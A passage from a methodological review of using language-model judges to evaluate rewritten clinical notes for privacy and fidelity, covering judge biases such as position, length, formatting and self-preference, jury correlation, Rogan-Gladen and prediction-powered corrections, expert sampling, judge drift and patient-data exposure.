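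Researchers should report how many verdicts changed when the order of the two texts was swapped. They should also repeat some comparisons without swapping, because a judge that varies from run to run will change some verdicts by chance.

A judge that calls two identical texts a tie can still be biased or inaccurate when the texts differ. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every identical pair a tie, but the order of the texts affected their verdicts once one text had what looked like citations. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), two Qwen models never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 tries. With a strict prompt, however, one of them chose the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, compared with 82% with a neutral prompt.

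Scoring texts one at a time avoids bias from the order of the texts, but scores can still depend on the order in which a rubric lists its score options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this effect and proposes rotating the list so that each option appears equally often in each position, then combining the results.

### Length and formatting

Published estimates of length bias conflict because researchers measure different things. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik had models compare answers with padded versions almost three times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one was +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, so Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers.

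Norman and colleagues instead used ordinary pairs of answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in a ranking of eight. This is not clear evidence of bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete. The paper also describes a more worrying result from a control in an earlier experiment, where some judges still gave high scores to long answers that researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

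Formatting had a larger effect than length or position in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly favoured text with headings, lists and similar formatting over the same content without it. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate.

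Biases towards neat formatting and longer text can both distort a comparison of rewriting methods. Software that masks identifiers leaves a clinician's abbreviations and untidy layout in place, while a language model may return a neat note with headings. A judge that rewards the layout will overrate the model's fidelity. A preference for length lowers the scores of methods that delete text. This could partly make up for the omissions that judges miss, but it would also penalise a method for removing a street address and reward one that adds padding.

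Researchers can remove most formatting before judging by converting every version to plain text with the same section order. To test for any remaining formatting bias, they can add headings to a copy of the source note, leave the rest unchanged, and have the judge score it for fidelity. It should get the same score as the source. Adding harmless repetition to a second copy would test for length bias.

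### When the judge scores its own model's work

Ansari and colleagues measured preference for a model's own output on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the measure is

D = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

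Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Since every judge ranks the same answer, a strong model is not counted as biased just because its answers are good.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. The published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. If it were the only judge comparing rewriters, it could make an average method look like one of the best.

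Ansari and colleagues found that the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when they revealed the authors' names, so hiding the names is not an effective remedy. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference either.

LLM judges probably favor text from their own model family because it is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word piece, and text in its own style gets higher probabilities. Awuni and colleagues studied four families of open models. Judges never scored their own text but sometimes scored text from another model in their family. They found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word piece, and gave it 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges did. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make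 the text both more predictable and more appealing.

Some researchers think self-preference is overstated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that general flaws in experiments can distort measurements of it. Ansari and colleagues' design accounts for differences in answer quality, but a model could still be right to rank its own answer higher than the other models do. Their physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known whether those higher rankings were justified.

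Pombal and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by using tasks that a program can check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. It was right about 97% of the tests overall, so the large ratio is relative to a low error rate. On HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4. These figures were measured against a majority vote of models, which is less certain than a program's answer. In the instruction-following tests, the bias was much worse for pairwise choices than for yes-or-no checks, which is a reason to judge fidelity fact by fact.

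A rewriter and a judge from the same model family may also have the same blind spots. If a model doesn't realise that granulomatosis with polyangiitis could identify the cardiologist, it may leave the disease in the note when rewriting and fail to flag it when judging. The privacy score would then be too good even if the judge had no preference for its own style. A fidelity judge could likewise accept "a treatment change" because it would have written the same thing.

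A judge's bias toward its own model family probably distorts rankings less when every rewriter comes from that family. In the study where a GPT judge's scores closely tracked how much medical data leaked, all the rewriters were GPT models, so this bias could largely cancel out of the ranking. It would not cancel out in a comparison of GPT rewriters with Claude or Gemini ones.

A judge from a family that supplied none of the rewriters is therefore a sensible default. If every strong judge belongs to one of the competing families, researchers can use several and leave out each judge's scores for its own family. But then a different set of judges scores each rewriter. Suppose all the texts deserve a 4, and the GPT judge gives everything 3.4 while the Claude and Gemini judges give 4. The GPT rewriter averages 4.0 from the other two judges, while the Claude rewriter averages 3.7 because its scores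 include the GPT judge's. Researchers need to adjust for each judge's severity before averaging, or use ranks.

The same adjustment matters when measuring self-preference with scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 94% of competitors, so it may have scored all answers harshly rather than being biased against its own.

### Text written by any model

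A judge from another model family may still favour model-written text. Genovese and colleagues describe an early case in which a GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones, even when people preferred the latter. *The Unreliable Judges* compares six language models with 71 human experts. The models favoured AI-written responses, although neither group could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written them.

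In the German audit, Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judges favour model-written discharge summaries because they reward surface features that model-written texts share. Qwen3-235B wrote all of these summaries and was also one of the judges, so it should have shown the strongest preference for them if recognising its own text were the main cause. Instead, other judges switched towards them more often when the order changed.

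The switches are poor evidence for that conclusion, though it is plausible. When the human-written summary moved from first to second place, the medical model MedGemma switched to the model's summary in 32% of cases and to the human-written one in 2%. A judge that favoured whichever text came first would also switch mostly to the model's summary. Support for human-written summaries fell from 84.6% among the experts to 66.3% with gpt-oss-120b, but choosing partly at random would also move a judge towards 50%. A cleaner test would compare how often each judge chose the model's summary in both orders.

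If an LLM judge generally prefers model-written text, it would tend to favor a language model's rewrite over a person's de-identified note. This bias would matter less when comparing two rewriters, unless one changed far more of the original wording. Researchers can test for it by having a model reword some source notes without hiding anything, checking by hand that the facts survived, and asking the judge whether each source or its rewording is the better clinical record. If the judge usually chooses the rewording, it is rewarding style.

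### Leniency, prompts and random variation

Leniency is easy to confuse with high quality. If a judge gives a set of rewrites an average of 4.5, the rewrites may be good or the judge may be generous. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) separates the two with a many-facet Rasch model. In its usual form, the model is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − severity − difficulty − thresholdₖ

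Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives score k. The terms on the right are the text's quality, the rater's severity, the criterion's difficulty and the difficulty of reaching point k on the scale. Fitting the model to many raters' scores estimates each rater's severity relative to the others, so if all the judges on a panel were lenient, the fit would not show it.

If a judge is equally lenient towards every method, the ranking stays the same, but more rewrites pass a fixed cut-off. Suppose a hospital releases rewrites that score at least 4 for fidelity. If the judge adds half a point to every score, the hospital will also release rewrites that deserve only a 3.5. A judge whose scores drift towards the middle of the scale makes methods look more alike. If one method deserves a 2 and another a 5, and the judge gives them 3 and 4, the gap shrinks from three points to one.

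In the German audit, a more detailed rubric increased every model's average scoring error, by between 0.015 and 0.25 points. This is surprising because the human raters had trained on the same rules. Pakull and colleagues suggest that long definitions override the meaning a model has already learned for a word such as "accurate", while examples refine it.

Example judgments reduced the scoring error for three models, by 0.055 to 0.08 points, and improved pairwise accuracy for all six. When the models looked for errors in the patient letters, examples raised one model's detection rate by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15, while the rules raised the rate for four models. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats. Genovese and colleagues note that adding examples made GPT-4o a worse judge in Croxford and colleagues' study of record summaries. A research team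 therefore has to test prompts on its own task, and then check the chosen prompt on texts that were not used to choose it.

The prompt should also avoid hinting at the answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests whether a judge's score changes when the judge is told that an answer is a refined version. Calling a text "the privacy-protected version" could have a similar effect, so neutral labels are safer.

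Random variation is the easiest problem to fix, because averaging several runs reduces it. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that, in the worst case, judges' ratings varied so much between runs that they were almost arbitrary. In the German audit, changing only the seed altered 7% to 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts, depending on the model. The models with the most stable scores were not the most stable at finding errors.

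### Several judges

A jury of different models should help when the judges make different mistakes. Genovese and colleagues describe early tests in which a panel of smaller models matched human judgments better than GPT-4 alone. Pombal and colleagues found that a jury of models from five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it, as expected when the model that wrote the text has one of the five votes.

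Juries are much less effective against mistakes that the models share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, a task that resembles checking a rewritten note for a fact. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The correction for several reviews of one case, as in MedCaseAgent's calibration, also applies to judges whose errors are correlated. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6.

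The nine-judge jury was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of statements, the jury scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed on a statement in the first set, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer, so the jury's agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. A team without reference labels doesn't know which judge is best, though, so a jury still protects it from relying on a bad one.

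In the German audit, the jury did not clearly outperform single judges. Pakull and colleagues tentatively attribute this to outlying results. They tested only one kind of jury, so other designs might do better. But if every member rewards model-like prose or overlooks the missing allergy line, the combined vote will contain the same error.

The choice of judges also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced jury from four model families with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates. The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Reporting each judge's ranking separately shows whether a method's win depends on the judge from its own family.

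The experts' sample also needs to include texts from every rewriting method. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, 2026) found that a judge's performance on French medical answers depended on which model had written the answer. A judge that experts have checked only on GPT rewrites may therefore make different errors on Claude rewrites.

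## What changes when thousands of texts are scored automatically

When an LLM judge scores thousands of texts, its random errors mostly cancel out, but its systematic errors remain. The confidence interval also narrows, which makes a wrong result look more certain. Researchers still need expert ratings to measure the remaining error, and the number of ratings usually limits the precision of the final estimate.

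### What a large sample adds

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. If a judge flags about 7% of texts as leaking, the 95% interval extends roughly five percentage points either way with 100 texts and half a point with 10,000. A large sample also lets researchers compare subgroups, such as psychiatric and surgical notes, and notice rare problems. A problem that affects one note in 1,000 will probably not appear among 100 notes but should appear about ten times among 10,000.

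Thousands of scores can look like more evidence than they are. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 published cases through 21 model variants 20 times each, or 25,620 runs per condition, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The repeats reduce the noise between runs, but there are still only 61 cases. One clinician checked the judge, whose F1 score was at least 0.97. That is very good, but any mistakes the judge makes consistently will recur throughout the results.

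Some systematic errors come from how the prompt defines what the judge should flag. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) found that judges greatly overestimate the amount of invented content in clinical notes if they flag everything the source does not explicitly state, because clinicians also write down reasonable inferences. Scoring more notes with such a judge makes the estimated rate more precise, but it stays inflated.

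### Ten thousand texts, 2% of which leak

Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 texts, and 2% of them contain enough information to identify the patient. The judge flags 90% of those texts (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the rest (its specificity).

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking texts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe texts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

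The judge flags 6.7% of the texts, more than three times the true rate. The usual 95% interval, 6.2% to 7.2%, excludes the true rate because it accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. Most flags are false alarms because there are 49 safe texts for every leaking one, so even a 5% error rate on safe texts produces more false alarms than there are real leaks.

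### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, starts from the two sources of flags. If θ is the true share of leaking texts and p is the share that the judge flags, then

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

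In the example, θ = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, which is exactly 2%.

This works perfectly only because the example supplies the judge's true error rates. In practice, the 95% specificity might be an estimate from 100 texts that experts had rated safe, of which the judge cleared 95. The true specificity could then be between about 89% and 98%. If it is 98%, the corrected leak rate is about 5%. If it is 93.3% or lower, false alarms could account for every flag, and the corrected rate is zero. The 10,000 texts could therefore contain anywhere from zero to about 500 leaks.

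Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting the corrected rate with an interval that includes this uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here n is the number of texts the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and leaking texts experts rated. If m₀ and m₁ are both 100, the term for the safe texts makes up about 99% of the variance in the example, so scoring a million texts instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval.

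When leaks are this rare, researchers may get a better estimate without the judge. If experts counted the leaks in a random sample, their estimate would have less than a third of the variance of the corrected estimate, with the same number of expert ratings. Lee and colleagues derive when the correction gives a better estimate than expert ratings alone. For a 2% leak rate, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and leaking texts would have to be right more than 98% of the time. They also tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human ratings alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

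*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to medical text. GPT-4o judged models' answers to 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, and medical students checked 100 of the answers and found only 13 wrong. The judge had accepted two of those 13, a false acceptance rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 42%. That uncertainty alone could put one model's corrected accuracy, published as 48.1% plus or minus 5.0 points, anywhere from about 22% to 54%. The paper also reports in its text that the judge accepted 63 of the 100 answers, but its table shows 85.

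### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, measures the judge's average error on texts that experts have also rated, then subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest. For example, a judge might give 9,500 released texts an average fidelity score of 4.5. On another 500 texts, drawn at random, the judge's scores average 4.4 and the experts' average 4.1. The judge's scores are 0.3 points too high on average, so the corrected average is 4.2. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, PPI can use any numerical scale and doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

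A later version, PPI++, controls how much influence the judge has:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best value depends on how closely those scores track the experts'.

In the leak example, suppose experts read 500 random texts and find 12 leaks, or 2.4%. The judge flags 8.0% of those 500 but only 6.6% of the other 9,500, which suggests that the sample is slightly riskier than the collection. The best λ is about 0.25, which lowers the estimate to about 2.1%. Ordinary PPI, which sets λ to 1, would lower it to 1.0%. That gives this judge too much weight, and its false alarms would make the estimate less precise than one based on the experts' ratings alone.

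Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge adds. If experts rate n of the N texts, their ratings are worth

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

ratings without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. In the example ρ² is only about 0.23, because most flags are wrong, so the 500 ratings are worth about 640. If half the texts leaked, the same judge would make them worth about 1,600. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2.

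With this kind of correction, having the judge score more texts reduces the variance without adding bias, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains for ranking tasks. But the gain is limited. In the leak example, however many texts the judge scored, the 500 expert ratings would never give a more precise estimate than about 650 expert ratings would alone.

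Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs the experts' sample to be a random draw from the collection, or one that researchers can reweight to match it. The researchers must also not have used those texts to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is on the rest. PPI corrects the judge only towards the experts' opinion, so any mistakes the experts share with the judge remain.

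*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using a random 10% of the votes for correction. Its 90% intervals should contain the true win rate 90% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost always contained it for some combinations of judge and chatbots and never did for others. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative.

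Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when the share of bad texts differs between the experts' sample and the collection, whereas PPI becomes biased. This could help a hospital reuse old expert ratings, but the judge's error rates must have stayed the same, which is doubtful if the hospital has changed its rewriter or started releasing a different kind of note. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another correction, based on maximum likelihood, that assumes limits on how bad the judge can be.

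For a random sample from the collection, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

### When a ranking survives a biased judge

Researchers often care less about the exact leak rate than about which rewriter leaks less. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both rewriters, the difference between their flag rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This shrinks the gap but preserves the order, as long as the judge does better than chance. In the example, rewriters that leak in 2% and 4% of texts would have flag rates of 6.7% and 8.4%.

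The judge can rank two rewriters in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. For example, if rewriter B leaks half as often as rewriter A but garbles some medical phrases, and the judge wrongly flags these as leaks, B can appear to leak more than A.

| | True leak rate | Safe texts cleared | Flagged | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter A | 2% | 95% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
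| Rewriter B | 1% | 92% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The judge ranks the better rewriter second. With 10,000 texts from each rewriter, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so a significance test would support the wrong ranking. Applying the judge's error rates on A's texts to B's makes the mistake bigger, because the correction divides by 0.85. Liao and colleagues took a similar risk when they estimated their judge's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to five models.

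*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows on real data that an LLM judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Two language models answered biology exam questions, and the first was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. A Mistral judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate expert labels for each model got the direction right but put the lead at about 15 points, roughly three times its true size.

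Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and checking whether the values differ. They differed clearly in the biology test, which was a warning against sharing a correction between models. In a mathematics test, the check found no clear difference, but the shared correction produced a significant gap between two models that were almost equally accurate. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction, so each rewriter needs its own expert ratings.

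Good agreement with experts doesn't rule out a false difference either. Arawjo had six models score 860 essays by English learners on four topics and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many papers would call "substantial". The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had rated one topic about 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low on a five-point scale. With PPI, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

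In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This happens because a judge that agrees closely with experts has little random error, so even a small bias towards one method becomes statistically significant.

### The few texts that carry most of the risk

An accurate average can hide the patients at highest risk. Suppose 9,980 of the 10,000 texts each give an attacker a 0.01% chance of identifying the patient. The other 20 each give an 87% chance, like the cardiologist's note when the attacker knows her town. The average risk is under 0.2%, but those 20 texts account for about 95% of the expected identifications.

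If a judge misses all 20 dangerous texts in a collection of 10,000, scoring them 1 instead of 5 on a five-point risk scale, the collection's average falls by only 0.008. A rewriter that makes the other 9,980 texts slightly vaguer would improve the average more than one that fixes the 20 dangerous texts, though it would protect far fewer people.

Statistical correction doesn't solve this, because it estimates how many texts leak without identifying them. In the example with the 2% leak rate, an expert who reviewed all 670 flagged texts would find 180 leaks and miss the 20 among the 9,330 texts that the judge cleared. To find those, the expert would have to read about 470 cleared texts per leak. The missed leaks may also be the worst, because they are more likely to be revealing combinations of indirect identifiers than names left in by mistake, which a judge easily catches.

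Researchers should therefore report the number of high-risk texts as well as the average, and describe the worst ones that experts found.

### Which texts the experts should read

A purely random validation sample can be used for the corrections above, but it contains few failures. A random 500 of the 10,000 texts would include about ten leaks and would have a 36% chance of including none of the 20 most dangerous texts. A sample of only suspicious texts contains more failures, but it can't show how common failures are overall or reveal the ones nobody suspected.

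Combining the two works better. With 500 expert readings available, researchers could draw 250 texts at random from the 670 that the judge flagged and 250 from the 9,330 that it cleared. They should expect about 67 leaks in the first group and one or none in the second. The raw leak rate would be about 13%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents flagged texts. Researchers therefore have to weight each text by the number of texts it represents, which is 670/250, or 2.7, for a flagged text and 9,330/250, or 37, for a cleared one. The 67 leaks among the flagged texts then represent about 180 in the whole collection, and a single leak among the cleared texts would add 37.

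The standard error of this estimate is about half that of 500 purely random readings. The estimate is weakest for the cleared group, which could still contain about 110 texts with leaks even if the experts find none in the 250 they read. A hospital mainly worried about missed leaks should move more of its readings to this group.

The same weighting works for other suspected failures, such as rare diagnoses, texts that became much shorter, or texts on which two judges disagree. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes calculating a prediction interval for each score and treating a wide one as a warning. Wide intervals could also guide the selection. Every text in the collection must have a known, non-zero chance of selection, or the weights will be wrong. Chen and colleagues show how to include such weights in a PPI-style estimate. The experts should not know why they are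 reading a particular text. Planted errors are useful for measuring sensitivity but should stay out of the estimated leak rate, because they don't come from the collection.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert ratings for each method being compared. If the methods rewrote the same source notes, the experts should rate every method's version of each sampled note. Thirty ratings may be enough for average fidelity scores when the judge is good, but they are far too few for rare leaks. If 2% of texts contained leaks, a random sample of 30 would include no leaks more than half the time.

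### When the judge changes

Companies update and withdraw the models they host, so a judge may change or become unavailable during a long project. If an update raised the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 7%, the share of flagged texts would rise from 6.7% to 8.7% even though the releases were no less private.

Switching to a different model can have a much larger effect. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, had three frontier models score the same answers to diagnostic cases with the same rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 57%. The differences depended on the task, so researchers can't correct them by adding a constant. Claude was the harshest of the three on one set of cases but gave higher scores than the physicians did on another. Updates to a single model probably cause smaller shifts.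 *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

Researchers should use a dated version of the model where the company offers one, and report it with the exact prompt and settings. They can also keep a fixed set of expert-rated texts and have the judge rescore them with every new batch. If those scores shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge has changed. As Fiedler notes, researchers can then run the new judge on the existing sample and recalculate the correction without having the experts rate the texts again. They should do this before combining scores from two versions.

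### Sending patients' notes to an outside judge

A fidelity judge has to read the source notes, which contain names, dates and everything else the rewriter was supposed to hide. Using a company's hosted model to check the 10,000 texts in the example would expose all 10,000 patients to that company, while releasing the texts unchecked would expose about 200 to anyone who reads them. Exposure to a company bound by contract is much less dangerous than exposure to the public, but the hospital should still count it among the risks of the evaluation. A privacy judge that reads only the released texts exposes less, though some of those texts still contain identifying details. Judges' explanations can also quote patients' details, so the hospital has to protect the saved outputs as carefully as the notes.

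Running the judge on the hospital's own computers avoids sending notes outside the hospital and prevents unannounced updates to the model. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model that fits on one 80 GB graphics processor, to imitate physicians' scores. On the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. GPT-5 reached 30%, Claude 28% and Gemini 68%. They repeated the rarer scores during training so that the model wouldn't learn to give only the most common one. The result is encouraging for local judges, but the task was grading clinical reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a local model can judge privacy or the fidelity of rewritten notes.

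Hospitals can compare local and outside judges on invented notes without exposing real patients' information. Poulett and colleagues have released 20 to 50 notes for each of 70 invented patients. No clinician has reviewed this version of the dataset, and GPT-4o both wrote the notes and ran the automatic checks, so the notes may contain errors that GPT-4o tends to miss. They are still good enough to show whether an outside judge catches many more planted leaks and omissions than a local one. A hospital still has to measure the error rates for the final correction on its own notes.
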